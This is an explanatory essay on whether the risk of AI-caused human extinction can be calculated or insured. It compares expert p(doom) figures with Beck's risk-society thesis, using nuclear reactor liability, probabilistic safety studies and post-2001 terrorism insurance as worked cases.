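# Probability estimates of AI existential risk and the claim that catastrophe is incalculable

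## What it means to call a catastrophe incalculable, and what p(doom) measures

AI researchers and executives often put a percentage on the chance that AI will kill humanity or permanently take control away from it. This figure is informally called p(doom), where "p" stands for probability. An older argument in sociology holds that the gravest dangers of modern technology cannot be calculated, and that no insurer can cover them.

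In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In October Anthropic warned prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. These statements are compatible, because Hubinger was talking about how likely a catastrophe is and the company about who could pay for it. People often confuse the two problems because they use the word "incalculable" for both.

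### Risk, uncertainty and two kinds of probability

In everyday speech, "risk" means any chance of something bad. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" only for cases with measurable odds and "uncertainty" for cases without them.

On this account, odds are measurable when there is a group of similar cases to count. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottle will burst, but a steady share of them do, so the maker counts the breakages and adds their cost to the price of the rest. That share is a frequency, and the set of past cases used to calculate it is a reference class. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory may settle on a 70% chance that the extension will be profitable. But there is no set of near-identical extensions to count, so the 70% is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly the manufacturer believes it. One common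 way to give such a number meaning is to imagine a bet. A person who believes something at 70% should think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it turns out true.

Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat estimates like the manufacturer's as objective probabilities, even though people can write them as fractions, which makes them look like probabilities. People can still state a number under uncertainty in his sense, but it rests on judgement rather than a count.

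He also qualified this in two ways that matter for AI. Nothing is wholly unique, so it is always possible to form some reference class if the standard of similarity is loose enough, though perhaps not one worth using. And even when events have little in common, the same person may be judging them. Someone can then count how often that forecaster's past judgements were right, and so measure the forecaster's reliability as a frequency even if the event itself is a one-off.

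In *The General Theory of Employment*, the British economist Keynes (1937) ranked examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain at all, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. He saw no scientific basis for any calculable probability about a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead: "We simply do not know." Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads Keynes as treating quantifiable risk as the special case and uncertainty as a matter of degree. Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and that they behave as if they knew the odds. He thought they tend to distrust their own judgement and fall back on what everyone else seems to believe. When many experts give similar numbers, the agreement may therefore come partly from copying.

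A probability of extinction from AI is subjective because there is no set of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI in which to count how many went extinct.

### How insurance works, and how it fails

Insurance is a useful example of what calculation requires, because an insurer has to quote a price. The insurer collects a small, certain payment (the premium) from many people and pays the few who suffer a loss. To set the premium, it needs some idea of how often claims arrive and how large they are. *Non-Life Perils and Coverages*, a reference chapter for actuaries, calls these frequency and severity (Sherwood, 2023).

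Take 10,000 houses worth $100,000 each, and give each a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in any year. The house and its odds come from Kunreuther (1998), in *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage*. The average loss is $100 per house per year, which is little comfort to an owner with one house, who loses either nothing or everything. An insurer that covers all 10,000 expects ten fires a year, costing $1 million. If the fires are independent, meaning that one fire makes no other more likely, the number seldom strays far from ten. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is

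$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999} \approx 3.2 \text{ fires}$$

or about $316,000. Divided among the owners, that is about $32 each. An owner alone faces a standard deviation of about $3,160, so pooling has cut the spread a hundredfold. If the insurer charges $200 a house, it collects enough for 20 fires (ignoring its running costs), and more than 20 will occur in about one year in 600. Even then the shortfall will probably be a house or two, and a modest reserve covers it. The value of each house puts a ceiling on each claim, which helps as well.

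Suppose the same houses are all in one dry wooden town, where any fire burns all of them. Each house still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning, and the average loss is still $100. But in 999 years out of 1,000 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it owes $1 billion against $2 million in premiums. Pooling no longer reduces the spread per house, which is back at $3,160. The insurer runs short less often than before, one year in 1,000 instead of one in 600, but the shortfall is now large enough to ruin it.

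To keep its promise, the insurer would need a billion dollars on hand, and investors would want a return for risking that much. Suppose they ask for 5% a year more than their money would earn in a safe investment. That comes to $50 million a year, or $5,000 per house, to cover an average loss of $100. Few owners would pay that, so the town is uninsurable in the practical sense that no private insurer will cover it at a price buyers will accept, even though everyone knows the odds exactly.

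Damage that strikes many policyholders at once is a correlated loss. Most real fires fall between the two examples, but Kunreuther notes that the New York fire of 1835 put most of the city's fire insurers out of business. When an insurer cannot pay, its policyholders bear the loss themselves. Insurers protect themselves by capping what each policy pays and by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer that covers a thousand wooden towns in different regions can spread the risk across towns, as an insurer spreads it across houses. This works as long as enough of the pool escapes the fire. Human extinction would spare no part of the pool, and no reinsurers or claimants would survive it.

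Correlation also makes the odds harder to learn. If fires are independent, an observer of 10,000 houses gets 10,000 cases a year, but an observer of the wooden town gets only one. The chance of a century without a fire is 90% if the true yearly odds are 1 in 1,000 and 95% if they are 1 in 2,000, so observing such a century gives almost no help in deciding which is right. Kunreuther reports that specialists in earthquakes and hurricanes would like records covering 100 to 500 years, for much the same reason.

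### Three meanings of "incalculable"

In *Living in the world risk society*, the sociologist Beck (2006) listed incalculability and the impossibility of compensation as separate features of global dangers. Incalculability itself covers two different claims. Together with the impossibility of compensation, that makes three, and each can be true without the others.

- There may be no basis for a probability. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London once insured businesses against the postponement of a royal coronation, which Knight described as close to pure guesswork. Yet the policy could fix the sum at stake, and money could make good the loss.
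- The harm may have no limit or price. In the St Petersburg game, an old puzzle in mathematics, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The odds are exact and every payment is only money. But each possible outcome adds another dollar to the average payment, without end, so no premium is high enough to cover the promise.
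- Compensation may be impossible. Actuaries know the odds of death at a given age very well, and a policy can name a fixed sum. Nobody can pay the dead person, though. Knight observed that life insurance really covers the loss of earning power.

None of these is the same as being uninsurable. The wooden town is uninsurable even though its odds are known, its damage has a ceiling and money could rebuild it. Insurers covered the coronation by guessing at the odds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reported that the company's warning covered insurers' "capacity or expertise", which are two different problems, a lack of capital to pay a huge claim and a lack of knowledge to price it.

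Compensation for human extinction is impossible by definition, because nobody would be left to receive it. Any price put on extinction is very hard to defend for the same reason. It is still an open question whether there is any basis for estimating the probability of extinction, and p(doom) is relevant only to that question. Answering Beck with "10%" therefore addresses at most a third of his complaint. Arguments about compensation, in turn, can't show that the odds are unknowable.

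### What p(doom) refers to

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains p(doom) as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner adds that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A global catastrophe, as forecasting studies use the term, is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The categories overlap, since extinction is both, but neither contains the other. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would be only a global catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, while a permanent AI takeover that killed no one would be only an existential one. So one person can consistently assign a probability of 5% to extinction,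 15% to existential catastrophe and 20% to global catastrophe, and a journalist could report any of the three as that person's p(doom).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a p(doom) of 10% to 25%. Scribner describes this as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Nolan as the probability that AI destroys humanity. The figure cannot be his estimate of both unless he thinks every catastrophic outcome would destroy humanity.

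Estimates of different things can also be close by coincidence. Scribner puts Elon Musk's p(doom) at around 20%. The same article charts expert estimates that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland collected, including a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. "Catastrophic harm" is probably a lower bar than doom, and the experts' estimate covers only the period to 2030 and assumes that development continues on its current path.

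Deadlines deserve some arithmetic. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and thinks the danger will stay constant. Humanity then has a 90% chance of getting through each decade, and the chance of extinction within fifty years is

$$1 - 0.9^{5} \approx 41\%$$

If instead all the danger falls in the decade when the most capable systems first appear, the fifty-year figure is also 10%. To convert between deadlines, a reader needs to know how the forecaster expects the danger to change over time, which a percentage alone doesn't show.

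Even people who estimate p(doom) may regard their figures as guesses rather than measurements. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, put it at 10% to 20% in August 2026. According to Scribner, Hinton also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

### Numbers that direct conduct

A wild guess can still have effects. In lectures in the late 1970s, the French philosopher Michel Foucault introduced the term "governmentality" for the knowledge and practices people use to direct their own conduct or that of others. In this sense, schools, clinics and insurance companies govern, as well as states. A technique of government is a procedure, such as a statistic or an insurance table, that makes something manageable for those who direct conduct.

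The mutual fire insurers of nineteenth-century New England show how this works. After an inspection in 1865, the president of one of them, Boston Manufacturers, noted that a mill could renew its policy at the old rate if it added another force pump, but would otherwise have to pay more. Kunreuther writes that another insurer accepted only buildings with automatic sprinklers. The higher rate gave the mill owner a reason to add a pump without an order from the state, and that incentive would have been just as strong if the insurer had badly misjudged the chance of a fire.

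So the influence of an estimate is not evidence of its accuracy. A careful estimate can also go unread and change nobody's behavior. Beck, who called the definition of risk a "power game", would have wanted to know who sets the number and who has to live with it.

Any published probability of catastrophe, whether for a reactor or an AI system, therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether the number improves knowledge, given how it was produced and what could show it to be wrong. The second is what people can do with the number that they could not have done without it.

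## Nuclear reactors: Ulrich Beck's case for dangers beyond insurance

The nuclear power plant is Ulrich Beck's main example of a danger that nobody can calculate or insure. Beck published the argument in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, and in English as *Risk Society* (1992). Reactors are a good test of his argument because insurers, engineers and legislators all had to put figures on reactor accidents and left a record of how they did so.

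### Beck's argument

In the book's opening chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, Beck recalls that people could smell the hazards of medieval streets and of the Thames in the early nineteenth century. Because nobody can smell radioactivity or pesticide residues, people learn about them only through instruments and theories, and whoever controls these has a large say over what counts as dangerous.

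Beck then considers the measures industrial societies adopted to deal with accidents, such as insurance and medical precautions. These work best when an accident happens in one place and is soon over. Fallout from a reactor can harm people far away and people born years later. Beck concludes that the established way of calculating risk "collapses", citing as an example that nuclear plants are "not privately insured or insurable".

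In a 1992 essay, *From Industrial Society to the Risk Society*, he turned that remark into a test. Engineers may call a plant safe, but insurers lose money if the engineers are wrong. Where private insurers refuse cover, society has moved beyond ordinary industrial risk and become what Beck calls a risk society. Sørensen (2018) summarises the theory in *Ulrich Beck* as being about risks that cannot be calculated and therefore cannot be insured against. Beck's test also assumes the converse, that risks insurers refuse to cover cannot be calculated. The wooden town is a counterexample, because it was uninsurable even though the odds of fire were known.

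By the time of the 2006 lecture, Beck had extended the argument to climate change, terrorism and financial crises, and he listed three features of such dangers. De-localization means that their causes and effects spread beyond any one place, over time, as with nuclear waste, and along chains of cause and effect too long for anyone to assign responsibility. Incalculableness comes partly from disagreement about values and partly from ignorance that science produces. When chemists invented CFC coolants, nobody could have suspected that they would damage the ozone layer, and nobody proposed that they did until about 45 years later. Non-compensatibility means that some harm is irreversible. Industrial societies accepted accidents because money could compensate for the damage. Where money can't, Beck follows the French scholar François Ewald in expecting precaution to replace compensation, so that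 governments act against dangers nobody has yet proved to exist.

Beck also explains why governments and companies go on claiming to be in control. *Governing terrorism through risk* (Aradau and van Munster, 2007), which disputes his theory from a Foucauldian position, quotes his view that the hidden central issue is "how to feign control over the uncontrollable". In the lecture he traces this to political incentives. Citizens expect the state to keep them safe, and a politician who did nothing before a disaster suffers more politically than one who overreacted. So politicians promise a level of safety they cannot deliver, or feed their children hamburgers to show that beef is safe. Every later accident then looks like a broken promise, and the public starts to see the institutions meant to manage the risk as a source of it.

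### What insurers refused, and why

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 first allowed American companies to own nuclear reactors. They soon began asking insurers about liability policies of $50 million to $100 million to cover harm to the public. In *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, written for fellow actuaries in 1959, Butler recalled that a $5 million policy was then "a big deal". He guessed that all the liability insurers in the world could offer a combined $20 million at most on any one risk.

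Congress asked the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to estimate the danger. Staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote most of the commission's report, which came out in March 1957. Butler admitted that he didn't understand most of it. Some of the experts thought the odds of a serious accident were too uncertain to put into numbers. Others shared that doubt but still gave estimates, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per year for a large reactor. The report estimated that if the core of a large reactor melted, the accident could kill anywhere from no one to 3,400 people and cause between about $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage.

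The size of the possible loss was enough to rule out full cover, whatever the odds. If an insurer had to keep $7 billion on hand for the worst property damage, and investors wanted the 5% a year assumed in the example of the wooden town, the capital would have cost $350 million a year for a single reactor. The range of odds also made it very hard to set a premium, but that problem was easier to deal with. Assuming the worst property damage every time, the average loss was $70,000 per reactor per year at the highest odds and $7 at the lowest. A power company could have paid several times $70,000, so an insurer could have assumed the highest odds.

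Butler also worried about claims that emerge slowly, such as a leukaemia that looks like any other leukaemia, or genetic damage that appears only in the next generation. Beck calls this de-localization in time, and Butler, an actuary, had identified it as an insurance problem 27 years before *Risk Society*.

Historians have studied nuclear insurance in Europe through Swiss Re, the Zurich reinsurer. Daston (2017), in *What Is an Insurable Risk?*, uses the company's reactor business to examine the question in the title. Kyrtsis and Rentetzi (2021), in *From lobbyists to backstage diplomats*, used papers from the company's archives to study insurers' part in the negotiations over nuclear law. They found that the insurers had no statistics to calculate the risk and were just as troubled by the lack of a legal framework, since nobody had settled who would be liable after an accident, or for how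 much.

The insurers tried to shape that law. They wanted the promised sum to cover each plant once, however many accidents it had, so that they could decide after an accident whether to renew. Governments preferred cover for each accident, because otherwise the state might have to pay for the next one. The insurers also wanted the state to take over all liability above a fixed amount, but they did not want it to guarantee everything, because plant owners would then have little reason to buy insurance. Some insurers feared that a full guarantee would indirectly nationalise their business.

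This weakens Beck's test. He treats the insurers' refusal as a disinterested judgment, but they had money at stake and were bargaining over where private cover should stop.

In 1956 American insurers formed two pools to cover nuclear reactors, in which 246 companies each put up part of the money for every policy. The pools offered $60 million of cover per reactor, about 30% of it from reinsurers, and the first policy took effect in March 1957. The companies also excluded nuclear damage from their ordinary policies so that they would not pay twice for one accident. Beck was therefore wrong to say that nuclear plants are not privately insured, though they are not privately insured for the full loss.

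### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress dealt with the rest in September 1957. The Price-Anderson Act divided the cost of an accident in three steps:

1. The owner of a large reactor had to buy all the private liability insurance available, which was $60 million.
2. The federal government promised to pay the next $500 million.
3. Above $560 million the law cancelled everyone's liability. If the damage came to more, a court would divide the $560 million among the victims.

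The promise protected anyone who might be liable, including the reactor's suppliers and the owner of an aeroplane that crashed into it. Butler said the cap existed because nobody knew what a major accident could cost. In the Brookhaven report's worst case, victims would have received 8 cents for each dollar of property damage, with nothing left for deaths and injuries.

Congress has renewed the Act several times and kept this structure, which some writers now propose to copy for AI companies. The main change came in 1975, when Congress began to replace the government's $500 million with a levy that all reactor owners must pay after an accident at any reactor.

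| | 1957 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $500 million |
| Next layer | $500 million from the federal government | About $15.8 billion from all reactor owners, after an accident |
| Limit on liability | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |

The $60 million of 1957 is worth roughly $700 million today, so the private layer has shrunk in real terms, even though the pools have had nearly seventy years to learn about reactors. Almost all the growth in coverage has come from the levy. Each owner's share is about $166 million per reactor, paid over more than six years.

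The levy weakens Beck's case because it is a form of mutual insurance, but the cap supports his case because it limits what victims can claim without limiting the damage. Radetzki and Radetzki, in *Private Arrangements to Cover Large-scale Liabilities*, observe that governments throughout the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries, regularly take on the top layer of compensation, sometimes by law and sometimes only by implication. They regard this as a subsidy to the industries that create the risk.

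### How engineers calculated the odds

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a new study of reactor accidents. The final version, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), came out in October 1975.

Rasmussen's team could not count meltdowns at large commercial plants, because there had not been any, but pumps, valves and pipes fail often enough to count. The team worked out how combinations of these failures could melt a core, then calculated the odds of a meltdown from the odds of the individual failures.

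This takes two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the parts that could have caused it. If a system fails only when several parts fail together, the engineer multiplies their probabilities of failure. If any one of several failures is enough, the engineer adds their probabilities, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

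Here is a short example with made-up numbers. A cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then has to start, using either of two pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100. Both pumps send water through the same valve, which sticks 1 time in 10,000. Emergency cooling therefore fails if both pumps fail or if the valve sticks:

$$(0.01 \times 0.01) + 0.0001 = 0.0002$$

In the event tree, the core melts if the pipe breaks and emergency cooling fails:

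$$0.001 \times 0.0002 = 0.0000002$$

That is 1 in 5 million per year. A full study repeats the calculation for thousands of combinations and adds up the results.

Multiplying the two pump failures assumes they are independent. Suppose instead that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a mistake by the mechanic who serviced them. The chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and the chance of a melted core rises to about 1 in 850,000, nearly six times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An insurer faces the same problem in a dry wooden town, where one fire can burn many of the houses it insures.

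Safety systems have also failed together in practice. In March 1975, while the team was finishing its work, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled many of one reactor's safety systems, but the operators managed to keep the core cool.

The team analysed two plants in detail, one in Virginia and one in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to a fleet of 100 reactors. It estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300. It expected most melts to kill few people or none, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity. The study's summary put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year for all 100 reactors combined, about the same as the chance of a meteorite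 killing that many.

These estimates combine both sides of Knight's distinction. The failure rate of a pump is a frequency. But analysts have to judge whether the tree includes every route to a meltdown and whether two failures are really independent, and the final figure is no more reliable than those judgements.

### The Lewis review and the accident record

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation in 1975, asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the panel approved of the method and wanted regulators to use it more. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it judged that their margins of error were "greatly understated". It blamed thin data and the difficulty of handling human error and failures with a common cause, among other things. The panel also criticised the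 summary as a poor guide to the study, and in January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Until then regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks and operator errors mattered more. So the study had taught engineers something useful about how reactors fail, even if its overall risk estimate was shaky.

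One reactor core melted at Chernobyl in 1986, and three melted at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 after a tsunami flooded the emergency generators of several reactors at once. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, which should have produced about one core melt at the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. There have been three core-melt accidents, or five melted cores if each Fukushima reactor counts separately.

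If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more by now would be about 8%, so the estimate looks low but can't be ruled out. The study's upper bound predicts about six accidents, so the actual number lies between the two predictions. The United States, where nearly all reactors resemble the two the team analysed, has had one such accident in almost 5,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one there was about 22%.

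The comparison depends on which reactors and accidents are counted. Chernobyl could be excluded because its reactor had a different design and no Western-style containment building. But counting only these accidents leaves out smaller ones, such as the partial melting of fuel at the experimental Fermi 1 plant near Detroit in 1966. The record can be used to detect an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but not one that is wrong by a factor of three.

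Regulators began relying on the estimates before that was settled. After Three Mile Island, the Commission returned to Rasmussen's method and came to use a core-damage rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark. Plant owners now cite such calculations when they ask for permission to change equipment or maintenance schedules. The estimates have become a technique of government in Foucault's sense, although nobody can measure the total probability directly.

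### Why the number did not bring full insurance

Congress renewed the Price-Anderson Act about two months after the final version of the *Reactor Safety Study* appeared, and kept the Act's cap on liability. Critics asked why the industry needed a cap if serious accidents were as unlikely as the study estimated.

In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total cost of the Fukushima accident at 23.4 trillion yen. About 8 trillion of this is for dismantling the reactors, which leaves roughly $100 billion for compensation and clean-up outside them. If every core melt did that much damage, and each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of one each year, the average loss would be $5 million per reactor per year. That is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that a large reactor earns from electricity. But an insurer covering one reactor would need $100 billion in capital, which would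 cost $5 billion a year at the 5% assumed earlier. If the world's 400 or so reactors shared that capital, each would pay about $12.5 million a year.

On these assumptions, a worldwide pool could offer full cover at a price owners could afford, but no such pool exists. Insurers would have to risk an enormous sum on a single event, and they would need far more if two accidents came close together. American owners also have no reason to seek full cover, because Congress has cancelled their liability above the cap. Heal and Kunreuther ask whether private insurance markets could manage nuclear risk more efficiently than the present system, but the cap makes it hard to find out.

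Removing the liability cap would not provide the money either. Japan sets no limit on a plant owner's liability, but before Fukushima it required owners to have only 120 billion yen of cover for each site, less than 1% of what the accident eventually cost. The state initially had to finance most of the compensation.

The reactor case therefore shows that insurers may decline to cover a loss in full even when its odds can be estimated. They declined to do so in the 1950s, shortly before the Brookhaven report supplied rough estimates. Eighteen years after that report, engineers had a much more detailed estimate, but private cover still fell far short of the possible damage. Better estimates neither reduced the possible loss nor provided the capital to cover it. Fackler makes a related point about who pays, arguing from nuclear liability and other cases that the costs of a risk can hardly be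 divided with complete fairness while the risk is new.

### Beck's reply

Beck knew that engineers had estimated the probability of accidents, and he had several answers. In the opening chapter of *Risk Society* he writes that however small the probability of an accident, it is too large "when one accident means annihilation". Reactor accidents have not meant annihilation, so the argument suits human extinction better than it suits Chernobyl. It also doesn't help anyone choose when every option is dangerous. In *All aboard the nuclear power superjet* (2008), Beck recognised that governments were weighing nuclear power against climate change, and thought such dangers often too different in kind to compare easily. Governments still had to choose, and the likelihood of each danger was relevant to the choice. Beck relied on probability himself in the same article when he warned that accidents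 become more likely as the number of plants grows.

He also objects that accidents cannot, strictly speaking, refute a forecast stated as a probability. This is fair for a single accident and odds of 1 in 20,000, but not for much lower probabilities. At 1 in a billion per reactor-year, the most optimistic figure in the Brookhaven report, the chance of even one serious accident in 20,000 reactor-years would be 1 in 50,000. Chernobyl and Fukushima have both happened, so nobody can reasonably defend that figure now.

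Beck's best reply is that the number leaves out what nobody knows, because safety studies estimate only certain quantifiable risks and everything else becomes an "unknown residual risk" that everyone has to live with. The *Reactor Safety Study* partly fits this description, since it left out sabotage and dealt only briefly with earthquakes and fire. A tree cannot include a route to disaster that no one has thought of, so its total tends to be too low, and the tree can't be used to work out by how much. In 1957, the experts who gave any odds differed by a factor of 10,000. In 1975, the study's upper bound was only about six times its central estimate, and the Lewis panel doubted that knowledge had improved that much.

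So the panel agreed with Beck that the estimate was stated too confidently, but it still thought such estimates were worth making. It could find the weak points because Rasmussen's team had published its trees and failure rates, which let other engineers check which failures the team had treated as independent. Someone who read only the summary, with its comparison to meteorites, could not do that. Beck's charge of concealment is fair against the summary but much weaker against the full study. Beck put his position more mildly in his 2008 lecture *World at Risk*, where he said that science can know the new risks "to a degree" and that the traditional methods of risk assessment and insurance are "no longer fully functional". The record of reactors supports this milder position better than the claim that calculation collapses.

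## Terrorism insurance after 2001: the Foucauldian reply to Beck

Beck and the engineers disagreed about how far to trust estimates of the probability of a meltdown, but both assumed that the danger existed before anyone estimated it. Sociologists who follow Foucault instead treat risk as something people produce by calculating, and some conclude that an "incalculable risk" is a confused idea. Terrorism is the hardest case for them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Beck wrote that terrorism takes the world beyond rational calculation and "into the realm of unpredictable turbulence", and American insurers soon declared it uninsurable.

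### The argument that no risk is incalculable

The first premise comes from François Ewald, a former assistant of Foucault's who wrote a history of French social insurance. "Nothing is a risk in itself," he wrote in 1991, adding that anything can be a risk, depending on how people analyse the danger.

In nineteenth-century France, an accident at work raised the question of whose fault it was, which set workers against owners. On Ewald's view, the accident became a risk when insurance treated it as a regular feature of industrial work, with a cost that everyone could share. The injuries were the same as before, but, as Aradau and van Munster retell the history, an injured worker could now collect compensation without demanding justice in court or in the street.

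The second premise is a definition. For Dean (1999), in *Risk, calculable and incalculable*, risk is a set of ways of putting events into a calculable form so that people can govern them. Dean then draws the conclusion:

1. No event is a risk in itself. It becomes one when someone analyses it in a certain way.
2. To analyse an event as a risk is to put it into a form that people can calculate and act on.
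3. So every risk is calculable, and "incalculable risk" contradicts itself.

If that is right, no risks are incalculable, and Beck's historical contrast between an industrial age of calculable risks and a later age of incalculable ones also fails.

The Australian criminologist Pat O'Malley adds an argument from practice that doesn't depend on Dean's definition. In *Uncertain Governance and Resilient Subjects in the Risk Society*, O'Malley (2013) accuses Beck of "a crude binary", in which people either have statistics or have almost no useful way to judge the future. Governments planned ahead long before they had statistics. Courts decide negligence cases by asking what a reasonable person should have foreseen, which doesn't require a table of frequencies. Even fire insurers ran stable, profitable businesses without actuarial tables well into the twentieth century, and actuaries who do have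 models often use them only as a guide.

O'Malley (2008) complains in *Governmentality and Risk* that Beck also treats risk as a single thing, although risk techniques vary and have very different consequences for the people they govern. For instance, a workers' compensation fund and a list of suspected terrorists both sort people by risk, but the fund pays them, while the list may lead to their arrest.

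### How terrorism cover disappeared and came back

Before September 2001, ordinary commercial insurance policies in the United States covered terrorism, often only because they did not exclude it. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 prices, and reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that. Insurers then asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism, and most agreed within months. Hemenway (2026), in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*, lists the industry's concerns: there were few past attacks to learn from, attackers choose their targets deliberately, and a single attack can hit many policies at once. Without terrorism cover, lending and construction were likely to stall.

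An official of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, testified that insurers and reinsurers had found terrorism "not an insurable risk at this time". The industry was lobbying the government to become its reinsurer of last resort, so it had a stake in this judgment, as the nuclear insurers had in theirs.

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. Congress described the aid as "temporary" and limited it to three years, during which the industry was supposed to develop what it needed to run a private market. Under the Act, insurers must offer terrorism cover with most commercial property and liability policies, on much the same terms as their other cover. Insurers and state regulators determine the price, and most customers can decline the cover.

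The federal government helps pay if the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses for the year pass $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible, equal to 20% of the premiums it earned in the relevant kinds of insurance the year before, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums that owes $700 million after an attack pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million, and the government pays the other $400 million. Once total losses for the year reach $100 billion, the government pays nothing more, and neither does any insurer that has met its deductible.

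The government charges no premium in advance but recovers money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. In 2026 it must do so whenever the insurers' own payments total less than $58.7 billion, and it must collect 140% of the amount due. After an attack as costly as those of 2001, the Treasury would therefore have to recover nearly everything it had paid, plus 40%, which makes the government closer to a lender than an insurer for losses of that size.

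None of these rules contains a probability. Congress dealt with the shortage of capital and left others to estimate the odds of an attack. A Foucauldian can point out that people are governing a supposedly ungovernable danger, and Beck could answer that they are doing so without having calculated it.

Congress has extended the temporary program four times, most recently to 31 December 2027. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034, according to *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty* (Recamara, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension without opposition on 28 September. The bills differ, and the House version changes how the Treasury certifies an attack. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reported on 29 September that the two chambers still had to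 agree on one text. The Treasury has never certified an attack, so the program has never paid a claim.

Insurers earned about $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). About 75% of the policies in the program, excluding workers' compensation, include some terrorism cover. These sales count against Beck, who wrote after the attacks that no private company would bear the cost of such catastrophes.

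But the sales are weaker evidence than they seem, because the law requires insurers to offer the cover. State laws also make them include terrorism in workers' compensation, with no limit on what they may owe. The same Treasury office judged that the private market still can't absorb the exposure without federal help. Reinsurance remains especially scarce for nuclear, biological and chemical attacks, which could cause the largest losses. One insurers' association told the office in 2026 that terrorism is "fundamentally an uninsurable risk", because nobody can predict when attacks will happen and because the costs could be catastrophic. Its members can still sell the cover because the program limits what they can lose, which also gives them an interest in keeping the program.

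### How modellers put odds on an attack

An insurer that sells terrorism cover has to charge something for it. Within about a year of the attacks, firms that modelled hurricanes and earthquakes for insurers were offering terrorism models as well. A catastrophe model of this kind has four parts:

- The hazard is the list of possible events and how likely each one is.
- The inventory is the set of buildings and people exposed to them.
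- Vulnerability is how much damage each event would do to that inventory.
- The loss is what the insurer would owe for the damage under its policies.

Modellers estimate the hazard from hurricanes largely from records of past storms. For terrorism, they use what they call elicitation, which means asking experts where and how attackers might strike and how probable each attack is. O'Malley, who cites work on insurance by Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle (2004) and by Philip Bougen (2003), calls this "expert-informed guesswork". The damage estimates are much better founded, because engineers know a lot about what a bomb does to a building. O'Malley accepts that natural disasters, military assessments and reactor failures are reasonable guides to the harm an attack would do.

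A made-up example shows how much depends on the guesswork. Suppose a truck bomb outside a certain tower would cost an insurer $400 million, and three experts put the yearly chance of one at 1 in 50, 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000. The modeller could take the ordinary average:

$$\frac{0.02 + 0.002 + 0.0002}{3} = 0.0074$$

That is about 1 in 135, and the average loss is about $3 million a year. But the experts differ by factors of ten, and with numbers like that many statisticians would multiply the three and take the cube root:

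$$\sqrt[3]{0.02 \times 0.002 \times 0.0002} = 0.002$$

Now the chance is 1 in 500 and the average loss is $800,000. The engineering is the same in both cases, and there is no record of truck bombs at this tower from which to judge which average is better.

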